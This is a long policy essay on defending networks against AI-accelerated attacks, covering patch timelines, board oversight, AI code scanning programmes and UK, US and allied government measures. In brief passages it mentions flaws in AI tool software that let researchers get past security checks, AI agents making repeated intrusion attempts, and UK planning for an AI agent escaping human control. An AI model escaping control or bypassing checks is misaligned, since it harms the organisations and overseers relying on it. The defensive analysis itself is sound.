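AI makes rehearsal more valuable because it leaves defenders less time to think. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, says the fastest AI-assisted attacks take 25 minutes from first access to stolen data, according to Power Magazine. CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws allows two hours just to work out whether a flaw qualifies and to call the right team. People would respond too late to stop an attacker that fast, so either the first containment has to be automatic or the network has to be segmented already.

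Under the same guidance, agencies must collect evidence from a machine's memory before they patch it, because that evidence disappears when the machine loses power. An unrehearsed team would probably get this wrong. Agencies must also check the worst cases for intruders after patching, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

NCSC New Zealand told organisations to "assume that they will be compromised". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said in its 24 June follow-up that organisations should collect activity records from all their systems in one place, where unusual behaviour is easier to spot. The Centre's longer guidance recommends looking for such behaviour because older tools look for the signatures of known attacks and can miss new ones.

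An afternoon's rehearsal for a dozen people costs little, but watching alerts day and night is expensive, and a small firm usually has to pay another company to do it.

### The three principles

The heads' principle that products should be secure by design and by default is mainly a demand on software makers. In May, Britain's NCSC more specifically asked technology firms to use memory safety where appropriate, according to Computer Weekly. Memory-safe programming languages rule out most memory errors, which are a large class of flaws. An organisation that only buys software can choose suppliers with a good record and ask how they find and fix flaws. Large customers may get an answer, but a small one such as a dentist's office won't, and governments have few ways to help it short of making suppliers legally liable.

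Organisations that write software can use AI to check it before release. New Zealand's guidance adds conditions that the agency heads left out. The AI tool should have only the access it needs and stay in a test environment, and organisations should remember that an outside service may receive their source code. The guidance also recommends listing the open-source components in each product, since attackers can use AI to search that code too.

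Defence in depth works only if the barriers are independent. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of two barriers. The chance of getting past both is one in a hundred if they are independent, but still one in ten if the same stolen administrator's password opens both.

Even independent barriers need monitoring. An AI agent that can make a hundred separate attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If staff notice it and cut it off after five attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. Firms in the FCA's review similarly said that resilience depends on how well several controls work together.

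The principle about unknown flaws limits the others, because nobody can patch or scan for a flaw that nobody knows about. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, argued that patching faster is not enough and that organisations must also expose fewer systems and design their networks better, according to Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. Of the five actions, reducing the attack surface, limiting access and preparing for incidents help most against unknown flaws. A company with little money should probably do the cheap parts of those three before it buys anything.

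### What boards could ask for

The agency heads asked boards to give security chiefs authority and resources, and to be confident that controls "will perform during a real incident". Boards need evidence for that confidence, but the heads did not say what kind.

The national agencies mostly gave leaders questions to ask. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) suggests asking how the organisation would cope with patching more often and what its last tabletop exercise found. The Australian guidance for company directors includes the question of whether the organisation could keep its most important services going if attackers compromised a critical system. These are good subjects, but several of the questions invite a simple yes from the security chief, which would tell the board very little.

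A board would learn more by asking for the result of a test:

| What management might say | Weak proof | Better proof |
|---|---|---|
| We know what is exposed | An inventory | An outside scan, with everything that was missing from the inventory |
| We patch quickly | An average time | The oldest serious flaw still open on a system facing the internet, and who accepted the risk |
| We could contain an intruder | A network diagram | A test in which hired hackers start with an ordinary employee's account |
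| We would notice | A contract for monitoring software | The time from a test alert on a Sunday night to the first human action |
| We could recover | A backup policy | A timed restoration of one critical service from backup |

Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary attack, help organisations find out who decides what, but they cannot show whether the backups work. Real tests risk some disruption, so a hospital would run them on a copy of its systems or at a quiet time.

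Unlike the statement, the Australian guidance also ranks the work. Reducing exposure and fixing vulnerabilities come first. Legacy systems, access controls and incident preparation are "short-term" priorities, defensive AI is medium-term, and secure design is a longer-term goal. The order is sensible, except that incident preparation should start at once. A first rehearsal needs little more than a meeting room, and the agency heads wrote that breaches will occur, so one could happen before the short-term work begins.

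### Isn't this old advice?

The advice is old, as the agency heads admitted. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the signatories, published *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* in 2011, and by the 2021 revision it was telling organisations to patch internet-facing services within 48 hours if an exploit existed. CISA's three-day limit is looser, yet in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* the law firm Wiley called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Five years after the Australian revision, then, its 48-hour standard had still not become normal practice.

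The British government also recommended, in an open letter, that businesses take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

The advice is not wrong just because it is old. Patching after 30 days may once have been defensible, because it left an organisation exposed for 10 days and avoided a lot of disruption. If the same delay now leaves it exposed for 28 days, the decision needs a new justification. The national guidance also goes beyond the usual list in its advice on AI agents' permissions and shorter patch testing.

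A stronger version of the objection is that repeating advice will not help if people still have the same reasons to ignore it. The main reason is probably how organisations assign blame. A manager who stops a production line to install a patch causes a visible loss, while postponing the patch usually causes no visible harm, and somebody else may have the job if a breach follows two years later. Some of the harm from a breach also falls on outsiders, such as patients whose operations a hospital cancels, so the organisation has less reason to pay for prevention than society does.

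Organisations also have limited capacity to fix flaws, and urging them to move faster does not give them more engineers. The Center for Internet Security compares the situation with stagflation, when prices rise but output stagnates, because reports of flaws keep increasing while organisations fix them no faster. Some schemes that handle these reports have closed because of the backlog. Responsibility is also divided. Allani argues that manufacturers, hospitals and regulators each own only part of the medical device problem.

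The warning can help a security chief persuade a finance director who has refused the same request for years, because it comes from six government agencies. It also makes it harder for an organisation to claim after a breach that it didn't know about the risk. But it does not add money, staff or a penalty, and the manager with the production line still faces the same choice.

Rules with deadlines have more effect than advice. CISA's directive gives federal agencies until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new patching times. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers to follow matching rules. A cloud company that wants government customers now has a commercial reason to patch quickly, and its private customers will probably benefit too. Australia's Department of Home Affairs also told government agencies that they must apply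 the fundamentals, and described what was coming as a "vulnerability storm". A private manufacturer with no government contracts has no such deadline, so the statement is only advice, and whether the company acts depends on whether a director reads the three pages and asks for a test.

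## Should defenders put AI tools or basic security first?

The agency heads gave boards two pieces of advice that compete for the same staff and money. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI and that defenders "must do the same", but also that success "will not come from having the most tools". The teiss trade-press article *Five Eyes shifts AI cyber debate* described the message for security leaders as less about adopting a new technology than about adapting existing plans. A large bank can do both at once, but the agency heads did not say how a firm with one IT manager should choose between them.

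### The case for AI tools

Attackers can now move faster than a security team can respond. Palo Alto Networks put the fastest AI-assisted thefts at 25 minutes from first access, and an analyst who gets an alert at 3 a.m. may need that long just to log in and work out what it means. Models have improved since. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Software can cut off a suspicious computer in seconds. A simple rule can do this without a frontier model, but it only catches behaviour that its author thought of.

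AI also makes it affordable for an organisation to search its own code, which no supplier will patch. The British government has tried this on a large scale in Project DROMOS, which grew out of the month-long trial that found 407 weaknesses. Two pilots found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories, where programmers store a project's code, across 18 departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October.

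In the first trial, the UK Government teams used such a search to find a flaw in how a department handled the code for an important public service. The department kept the code on GitHub, a website where outsiders can comment on proposed changes. A specially written comment would start an automatic process, which then ran part of the comment as a command. A stranger could have used this to steal the process's digital keys and tamper with the service's code. GitHub's usual protection against unknown contributors checks proposed changes, so it did not apply to a process started by a comment. Installing every available patch would not have removed the flaw, because the mistake was the department's own.

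Narayan told Parliament that the pilots had helped to "find and address" all 1,352 vulnerabilities, but "address" may not always mean "repair", since some weaknesses in the first trial had needed no repair. Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that officials had fixed every critical flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. But the government has not said how many were serious or which departments had them.

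It has set aside another £24 million for the programme. Model use in the first trial cost about £32 per finding. At that price, £24 million would pay for about 750,000 findings, so most of the money is presumably for people and repairs.

Alberta's provincial government searched far more code. Its technology ministry maintains about 1,280 applications for 27 ministries, and most of the code had never had a systematic security review. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how about 50 AI agents covered 466 million lines in 20 hours. The province's team estimated that the job could otherwise have taken six and a half years. BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* reported an estimate that doing it by hand would have cost more than $2 billion, though no government would have spent that much on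 it.

Each agent could get through about 130 lines of code a second because a conventional rules engine first flagged known patterns and Claude then reviewed the flags. Claude probably never read most of the code closely, although Anthropic says the scan found problems that traditional tools had missed.

Neither Anthropic nor the Government of Alberta's press release, *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, gives the number of flaws found or fixed. The release does say that AI agents could make work up to 20 times faster and cut the time to modernise systems by up to 95%, but both figures describe the same speedup. Alberta is therefore good evidence that AI can review old code quickly, but weaker evidence that the province is now much harder to hack.

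### The case for the basics

Most organisations already know about more flaws than they fix. In Verizon's 2024 data, organisations had not fully fixed 62% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. A better scanner would not have helped, because those flaws were already on a public list. Martin reported that, according to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked hackers often got in through internet-facing applications and flaws that the victim could have patched in time.

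Anthropic, which sells the AI tools, largely agrees. In its June research on exploits, it said it sees "a large fraction of real-world harm" coming from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. In its May update on Project Glasswing, it recommended basics such as secure default settings, strong login checks and full activity logs, arguing that these work "without depending on any single patch landing in time". NCSC New Zealand likewise called effective security controls the best line of defence as new vulnerabilities keep appearing.

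Attackers seem to exploit few of the flaws that Anthropic's models find. The security company VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck takes this to mean that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. It still suggests that an organisation worried about a break-in next month should first deal with the flaws attackers are already using.

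AI tools also bring new risks. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that researchers at Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced so that AI assistants can work with other computer systems. The researchers found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose a private network, and in controlled experiments they got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but not yet for many of the others.

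A scanner also produces a list of weaknesses that would help attackers if it leaked. The first British trial avoided part of this problem because the code was already public. The government planned to include private code in the second phase, where a leak would do more harm.

Still, AI can do some of the basic work itself. Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to reduce the attack surface of 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Commenting on the work, the security researcher Halvar Flake said that attack surface reduction "is the one thing that reliably works". A company could also ask a model to find forgotten accounts in a staff directory, a dull job that people tend to put off.

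### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw remains dangerous until someone has found it, checked it, and written, tested and installed a fix. The slowest step limits how many flaws get fixed. Suppose a department's scanner produces 400 findings a week, but its staff can check only 40, write 30 fixes, test 20 and install 15. If the scanner produced twice as many findings, the queue of unchecked findings would grow faster, but the department would still install only 15 fixes a week.

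AI has improved flaw-finding more than any other step. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Checking a flaw is harder, because a maintainer has to decide whether it is real, whether an attacker could reach it, whether somebody has already reported it, and whether it is outside what the project promises to protect. Garrity (2026) raises these questions in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and also compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A team that sorted its queue by Claude's ratings would have treated nearly all of these flaws as urgent.

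A better set-up helps. One British team passed each repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line before the team passed anything on. Similarly, when AISI searched its own cloud systems for unsafe settings, it got more conclusive and usable results from the methods that took more human effort.

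Writing the fix is easier for AI, at least when the organisation owns the code. In Alberta, Claude could often write a fix, test it and build the new version. Where code was too old or tangled to repair, it rewrote the program in a modern language. The province's online portal for a subsidy programme took five months to build about 25 years ago. The team could rebuild similar systems in as little as four to five days.

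Many of those old systems had no automated tests, so Claude wrote tests before changing the code. This saves a lot of tedious work, but a model that misinterprets a program may repeat the error in its tests. Alberta's engineers reviewed and approved every patch before release, which is a sensible precaution but means that patches can be released only as fast as people can review them.

AI helps least with installing updates. A government department that runs a website can update its own servers, but a company that makes hospital scheduling software has to wait for hundreds of hospitals to install each update.

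Anthropic's figures for open-source software show where the queue builds up.

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after checking | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, some of them possibly false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
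| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws. Even confirmed flaws were slow to reach maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 checked reports had gone out. Some of the other confirmed flaws may have reached maintainers in the unchecked batches.

VulnCheck was harsher, comparing the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and calling the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 are unchecked guesses. The 217 comes from a separate public ledger in which Anthropic records individual reports. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes there between its September and November reviews, while Anthropic's main total of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Even so, 629 patches in seven months is slow for a programme that gets free help from a leading AI company.

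VulnCheck has a better point about accuracy. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explained. Volunteers can still waste hours on a duplicate.

In October Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source projects that ask for it. The scanner sends its reports before anyone has checked them. By early November the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer software, had published their response to 34 of these reports. They had not yet assessed nine. Of the other 25, they had rejected 19, about three quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get more out of the scanner.

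Duplicate findings also strengthen the case for searching quickly. Anthropic has marked 1,654 entries as duplicates, and Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers are finding the same flaws within months, attackers may be finding them too, and keeping a flaw secret while it waits in a queue gives less protection than it used to.

From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of the customary 90 to deal with the most serious flaws before it publishes the details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense for a company with paid engineers, but when the maintainers are volunteers who already cannot keep up, attackers may read about a flaw before there is a patch.

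According to the same article, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An "issue" could be as small as a careless setting, so this figure is not comparable with the 629 open-source patches. But the gap is large, and the difference between paid engineers and volunteers probably explains much of it.

### Do defenders keep the advantage?

In its annual review, the NCSC judged that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI changes cyber security. Defenders own or run the systems they protect, so they can add sensors, make changes and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, while attackers have to take those systems as they are. But the agency added that the advantage "is not a given" and requires "clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption".

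AI makes each part of this advantage more useful. AISI and the NCSC have described how defenders can use it to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond to them. A defender who can change a system can harden it with AI's help, as Alberta did by rewriting old programs. A defender who has sensors in place can use a model to search their data for signs of an intruder. Automatic response is safe only if somebody has defined normal behaviour, because otherwise the software may treat legitimate activity, such as the payroll department's work at the end of the month, as an attack and block it.

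Basic security comes first because AI tools depend on it. A company that does not know which computers it owns cannot use AI to monitor them. If it has given every employee access to everything, an intruder with a stolen password looks much like a member of staff. AISI and the NCSC similarly urged organisations to build security foundations now so that defenders keep their advantage as models improve.

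Attackers need only one flaw to get into a network, which is why defenders are often said to have to fix them all. But a single alarm can expose an attacker inside a well-run network. Defenders can therefore miss a flaw and still stop an attack if the organisation has alarms and people or software that respond to them.

The NCSC's argument is weaker where defenders lack control over the systems they protect. A hospital owns its scanners but often cannot change the software in them. Open-source volunteers can change their code but cannot monitor the millions of computers that run it. A small firm that rents its email and accounts from large suppliers depends mostly on those suppliers' advantage over attackers.

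Defenders have adapted to automation before. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary, describes the worry in the 2000s about Metasploit and similar tools, which automated parts of hacking. Both attackers and serious defenders used them, and they became part of normal security testing. According to the commentary, AI will probably follow the same course, with the greatest danger in the period before defenders catch up. Unlike with AI, people ran the earlier tools on their own computers, so nobody could switch them off remotely.

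### Who can get the best models, and what if they lose them?

Model costs are a smaller obstacle than they look. The first British trial was cheap, and Alberta used commercially available Claude models. Staff who can check the results and repair the code cost more, and organisations without their own programmers don't have such staff.

The strongest models are harder to obtain. Canada's federal government got access to Mythos only in June, when it joined Project Glasswing, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). In October Anthropic offered access with fewer safeguards to more security teams it had vetted, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A town council is unlikely to qualify for either. This is less of a disadvantage for scanning code, because the British teams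 found that the set-up mattered more than the choice of model.

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for eighteen days in the June shutdown, with almost no notice. Older Anthropic models stayed available, so most customers could keep working with a slightly worse tool. That makes the episode more a warning about what a government can do than proof of serious harm.

The harm from a shutdown depends on what the AI tool is used for. A department that loses its code scanner for eighteen days can use another model or wait, but a hospital that relies on a remote model to watch its network overnight is unprotected from the first evening. An organisation can test how much it depends on its AI tools by turning them off for a day, with staff standing by, and seeing what stops. A shutdown ordered by Washington would not affect basic protections such as separated networks and cancelled accounts.

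Before the June order, the RUSI commentary had listed export controls among the risks of depending on foreign AI companies, along with changes in price, company policy and safety rules. It proposed a British-controlled platform that could switch between models, sending ordinary work to the best commercial model and secret code to one running on British computers. That seems a good plan for a government, though the local model would probably be some months behind the best commercial one. A British minister said in October, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). A small company can get much of the same protection by not building its security around one supplier's model.

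### Which organisations should start with which?

The right order depends mainly on whether an organisation writes its own software and whether it has people to act on what an AI tool finds.

| Organisation | Do first | Use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm that writes no software | Automatic updates, strong login checks, tested backups | Features already included in products it rents |
| Hospital or factory | Isolating old equipment, limiting suppliers' access | Finding forgotten devices, then watching the network |
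| Government or company with a lot of its own code | Reducing exposure and fixing flaws already under attack | Scanning its code at the same time, as fast as it can make repairs |
| Bank with a round-the-clock security team | Closing gaps in its logs and access rules | Sorting alerts and containing intruders |
| Software maker | AI scanning before each release, with engineers free to fix what it finds | Writing and testing patches |
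| Volunteer open-source project | Finding people to check reports and write fixes | Scans that the project has asked for |

Software makers are the clearest case for putting AI first. A flaw in their product puts every customer at risk, and customers cannot install a patch until the maker finds the flaw and writes one. Most other organisations should put the basics first, but if they wait until the basics are perfect, they will never start using AI. Where programmers and network staff are separate teams, the programmers can use AI to scan code without delaying work on passwords and backups.

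An organisation that scans its code should first measure how many flaws it can fix in a week, then scan only enough to find about that many. AISI recommends preparing with the NCSC's "10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities". The first scans should cover systems that outsiders can reach, because flaws there are the most urgent to fix.

AI that only reads alerts and makes suggestions can come next, because a mistake wastes just a few minutes of an analyst's time. AI that disconnects machines by itself should come last in most places, and with narrow permissions. In an office, a false alarm may cut somebody off from email for an hour, but on a hospital ward it could disconnect a monitor that a nurse relies on.

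## What did governments do after the warning?

In the five months after the statement, Britain committed £154 million to cyber defence, much of it for AI, and promised to consult on making technology companies liable for insecure products. The strongest American and Canadian measures were put in place just days before the six agency heads signed. Ministers and officials had been working on several of Britain's plans for months, though reporters often linked the plans to the statement.

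| Measure | Made public | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | November 2025 | The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November |
| Cyber Shield (UK) | April 2026 | £60 million for a first phase, no deployment date |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge (UK) | April 2026 | Launched on 7 July with 60 signatories |
| Faster patching in federal agencies (US) | 10 June 2026 | Agencies had until 7 December to adopt it |
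| Bill C-8 (Canada) | Before the statement | Law since June, with duties starting in stages |
| NERV Centre (UK) | October 2026 | £70 million, no opening date |
| Liability consultation (UK) | October 2026 | Promised for 2027 |

### Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is a planned national network of AI agents that would look for weaknesses in British computer systems and respond to attacks. Britain's NCSC published the plan on 7 July, fifteen days after the statement, but planning had begun before the warning. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea in April, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. On 27 May the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, said her agency had already developed a blueprint, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

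The plan pairs "red" agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend those systems. Suppose a water company joins. Its red agent finds that an old remote-access page lets strangers in, and its blue agent detects and cuts off anyone who uses it. The company's agents then send an alert to the agents at other water companies, which check for the same page.

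The NCSC listed six things it would need, including AI whose decisions people can rely on and understand, agents that cooperate across organisations, and national scanning and repair. National scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The agency admitted that some functions need "significant progress in research", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

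It is unclear who would be in charge during an attack. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the NCSC as wanting agents to "run national-level operations on behalf of the country". Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* reports that the NCSC also says the agents will work under the control and authority of their owners. A water company could reconcile the two by agreeing in advance what the agents may do. But somebody still has to decide what happens when agents in the national network try to disconnect a pump that the company's engineers want to keep running.

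In November the agency said that in the first phase it would supply the platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers would build the agents, Martin reported. The agents will start by detecting and blocking attacks. In July the NCSC had talked about finding weaknesses first and repairing them later, so the new NERV Centre may have taken over some of the search for weaknesses.

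Of the £60 million for the first phase, £25 million is for a challenge fund for British AI and security companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury will also explore a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Stan pointed out that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be deployed or how autonomous they would be.

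Keast-Butler expected the capability to be operational within five years, or by about May 2031. If the agency heads were right that the change was "months" away, the system meant to counter it will be finished long afterwards. Parts of the system could be useful sooner, but the NCSC gave no timetable for them in July.

Some security specialists thought the plan was aimed at the wrong problem. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told SecurityWeek that organisations being breached today are mostly "failing to get the basics right". Michael Adjei of Illumio, another security firm, doubted that defence could run at machine speed in organisations held back by old equipment and slow patching. The NCSC acknowledged that it had not yet seen an attack on real systems that was autonomous from start to finish. A country can reasonably prepare for such attacks early, especially if the research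 takes years, but a hospital that cannot spare an engineer to patch a server will also struggle to find one to supervise a team of agents.

### The NERV Centre

The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Treasury announced the centre on 24 October, and the budget four days later placed it at the NCSC.

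The agency already does similar work, scanning devices connected to the internet in Britain and warning their owners about exposed or vulnerable systems. Martin (2026), *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, found no explanation in the budget of how the new centre would differ, and the NCSC declined to comment. In its annual review, the agency says only that the centre will build on existing projects.

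With AI, the centre could plausibly work out whether attackers could combine several minor weaknesses to break in, and find hidden flaws in software that many organisations use. Ordinary scanning does both badly. Either ability would be valuable to a small firm that has never made a list of its own computers.

The centre would find flaws, but most organisations already know about more flaws than they fix. A warning helps a firm that had forgotten about an exposed login page and can switch it off that afternoon. It does much less for a factory that has known about its old control system for years and is waiting for the next shutdown to fix it. The government would do better to judge the centre by how many exposed systems disappear after its warnings than by how many warnings it sends.

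Together, the NERV Centre and Cyber Shield account for £130 million of the £154 million. The remaining £24 million is probably the money for Project DROMOS, the government's programme for scanning departments' code, because the government had set aside the same amount for it.

The statement was one of several possible reasons for the spending. HM Treasury said it wanted to protect the economic benefits of AI and depend less on other countries. The week before the announcement, newly found flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline, which probably made it easier to ask for the money.

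### Making technology companies liable

In the budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin called this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, although it was one bullet point in a 166-page document. Ministers have not said which department will run the consultation or what kind of liability they have in mind.

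Governments could choose civil liability, which lets victims sue a company for their losses. Or they could set security rules and let a regulator punish companies that break them, even if nobody has been attacked. Britain has done this since 2024 for makers of consumer smart devices, such as doorbells and televisions, and officials may consider extending that law.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, is already working on civil liability. Its consultation opened on 8 October and runs until 14 January 2027. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a consumer injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The Act was written for physical goods, so it is unclear whether it covers software. In *Product liability*, the commission provisionally proposes that the Act should cover software and AI systems, including downloads.

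It also proposes that, when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, a court could presume the product was defective unless the maker showed otherwise. That would help with software, because customers usually cannot inspect the code.

Even so, the reform would do little for most of the companies the agency heads addressed. The Act gives consumers compensation for injury and some property damage. The Law Commission would extend this to destroyed or corrupted data, and to damage to property that people use for both private and professional purposes. A freelance photographer who lost a laptop full of pictures might be able to claim. Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker whose 2025 hack cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, would probably still have to rely on its contracts to recover the cost of stopped production lines.

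Demands to make software vendors liable also predate the agency heads' statement, which did not mention liability. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in 2024 that the market did not reward companies for making secure products. In November 2025, a House of Commons committee named the lack of liability for software vendors among the most pressing dangers to Britain's economic and national security. The warning may have helped people who already wanted the change.

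### From advice to rules in Britain

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was Britain's main chance in 2026 to turn advice into legal duties. It covers operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers, but the version that reached the Lords put no obligations on software developers. The bill could also require technology providers to tell customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 28 November, the article described the bill as still going through Parliament.

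In August, UK ministers considered adding further measures for essential services to the bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, 2026). In October, they said they would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). They were also preparing for accidents in which an AI agent escapes human control, a danger the agency heads had not discussed.

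On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. It left the details to later regulations and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the critic Smith (2026) described a new clause from the same month, probably part of the same change, as much broader. Smith wrote that ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Britain would struggle to enforce such a power against a company with no British office or customers.

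A House of Lords committee thought the bill was too weak. It wanted ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough staff and money to enforce the rules (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Peers also debated making executives personally liable (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). Liability would give directors a much stronger reason to act than an appeal from six agencies, though it might also encourage them to hide problems.

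For most other companies, the government relied on the voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service and require their suppliers to meet a basic security standard. The first promise closely matches what the agency heads asked of boards, but the government had already announced the pledge in April, in the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, called the pledge's requests "modest" but expected such practices to become compulsory eventually.

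Banks and other financial firms already face more pressure because a regulator supervises them. The Financial Conduct Authority's advice on patching was similar to the agency heads', but a bank may later have to show its regulator what it did.

### The United States

The American government's most forceful measure was CISA's order that federal agencies patch faster. That order and the executive order of 2 June both came before the warning, so neither was a response to it.

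Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning made it more urgent for federal agencies and infrastructure operators to get advanced American models, with "the guidance and support necessary" to find flaws before adversaries did. At the time, the June directive still kept Anthropic's two newest models from all of these agencies and operators. The Commerce Department lifted the directive a week later.

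The United States was moving away from Britain's approach to software makers' responsibilities. US proposals to make software makers liable for flawed code had stalled for years because of disagreement over how much care they owe their customers. The Trump administration had also rolled back several secure-software requirements for companies that sell to the government, according to Martin. Federal agencies, meanwhile, had to patch their software faster.

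### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada's main law, Bill C-8, also came before the statement. Canada's clearest follow-up was the advice that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published two days after the statement.

In August, Australia published guidance for boards, which private companies are free to ignore. The Department of Home Affairs' instruction to apply the fundamentals covers only government agencies. New Zealand published guidance for network defenders four days before the warning, and both this guidance and the country's questions for leaders are only advice.

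### Is it enough to tell customers to defend themselves?

The agency heads assigned most of the work to organisations that buy software. There is a good argument for this, since only the customer can install a patch, cancel an old account or disconnect a forgotten server. Punishing the software maker will not make a company that ignored a free patch for six months install the next one any sooner. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, blamed organisations that had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" by keeping old systems and delaying upgrades.

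But customers cannot fix a flaw they don't know about, and they have trouble avoiding insecure products. The British government accepted in its assessment of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that vendors know much more about their products' security than buyers do. If buyers can't tell which products are secure, a careful vendor has higher costs and gets little reward for them, and urging customers to patch faster does not change that. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that companies lacked the commercial incentives to do so.

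It is also cheaper for one maker to remove a flaw than for ten thousand customers to guard against it. AI strengthens this argument, because the British government's cheap trial makes it hard for a large software company to argue that searching its own code before release is too expensive.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has argued that liability for software flaws would stifle innovation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a badly written law could do real damage. No large program is free of flaws, and a maker that had to pay for every one might stop selling to hospitals or raise its prices. A volunteer who gives code away could not pay. Under a better rule, a software seller's liability would depend on whether it had searched for flaws with the tools available, fixed what it found and supplied patches for a promised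 number of years. Customers would be responsible for installing those patches within a reasonable time.

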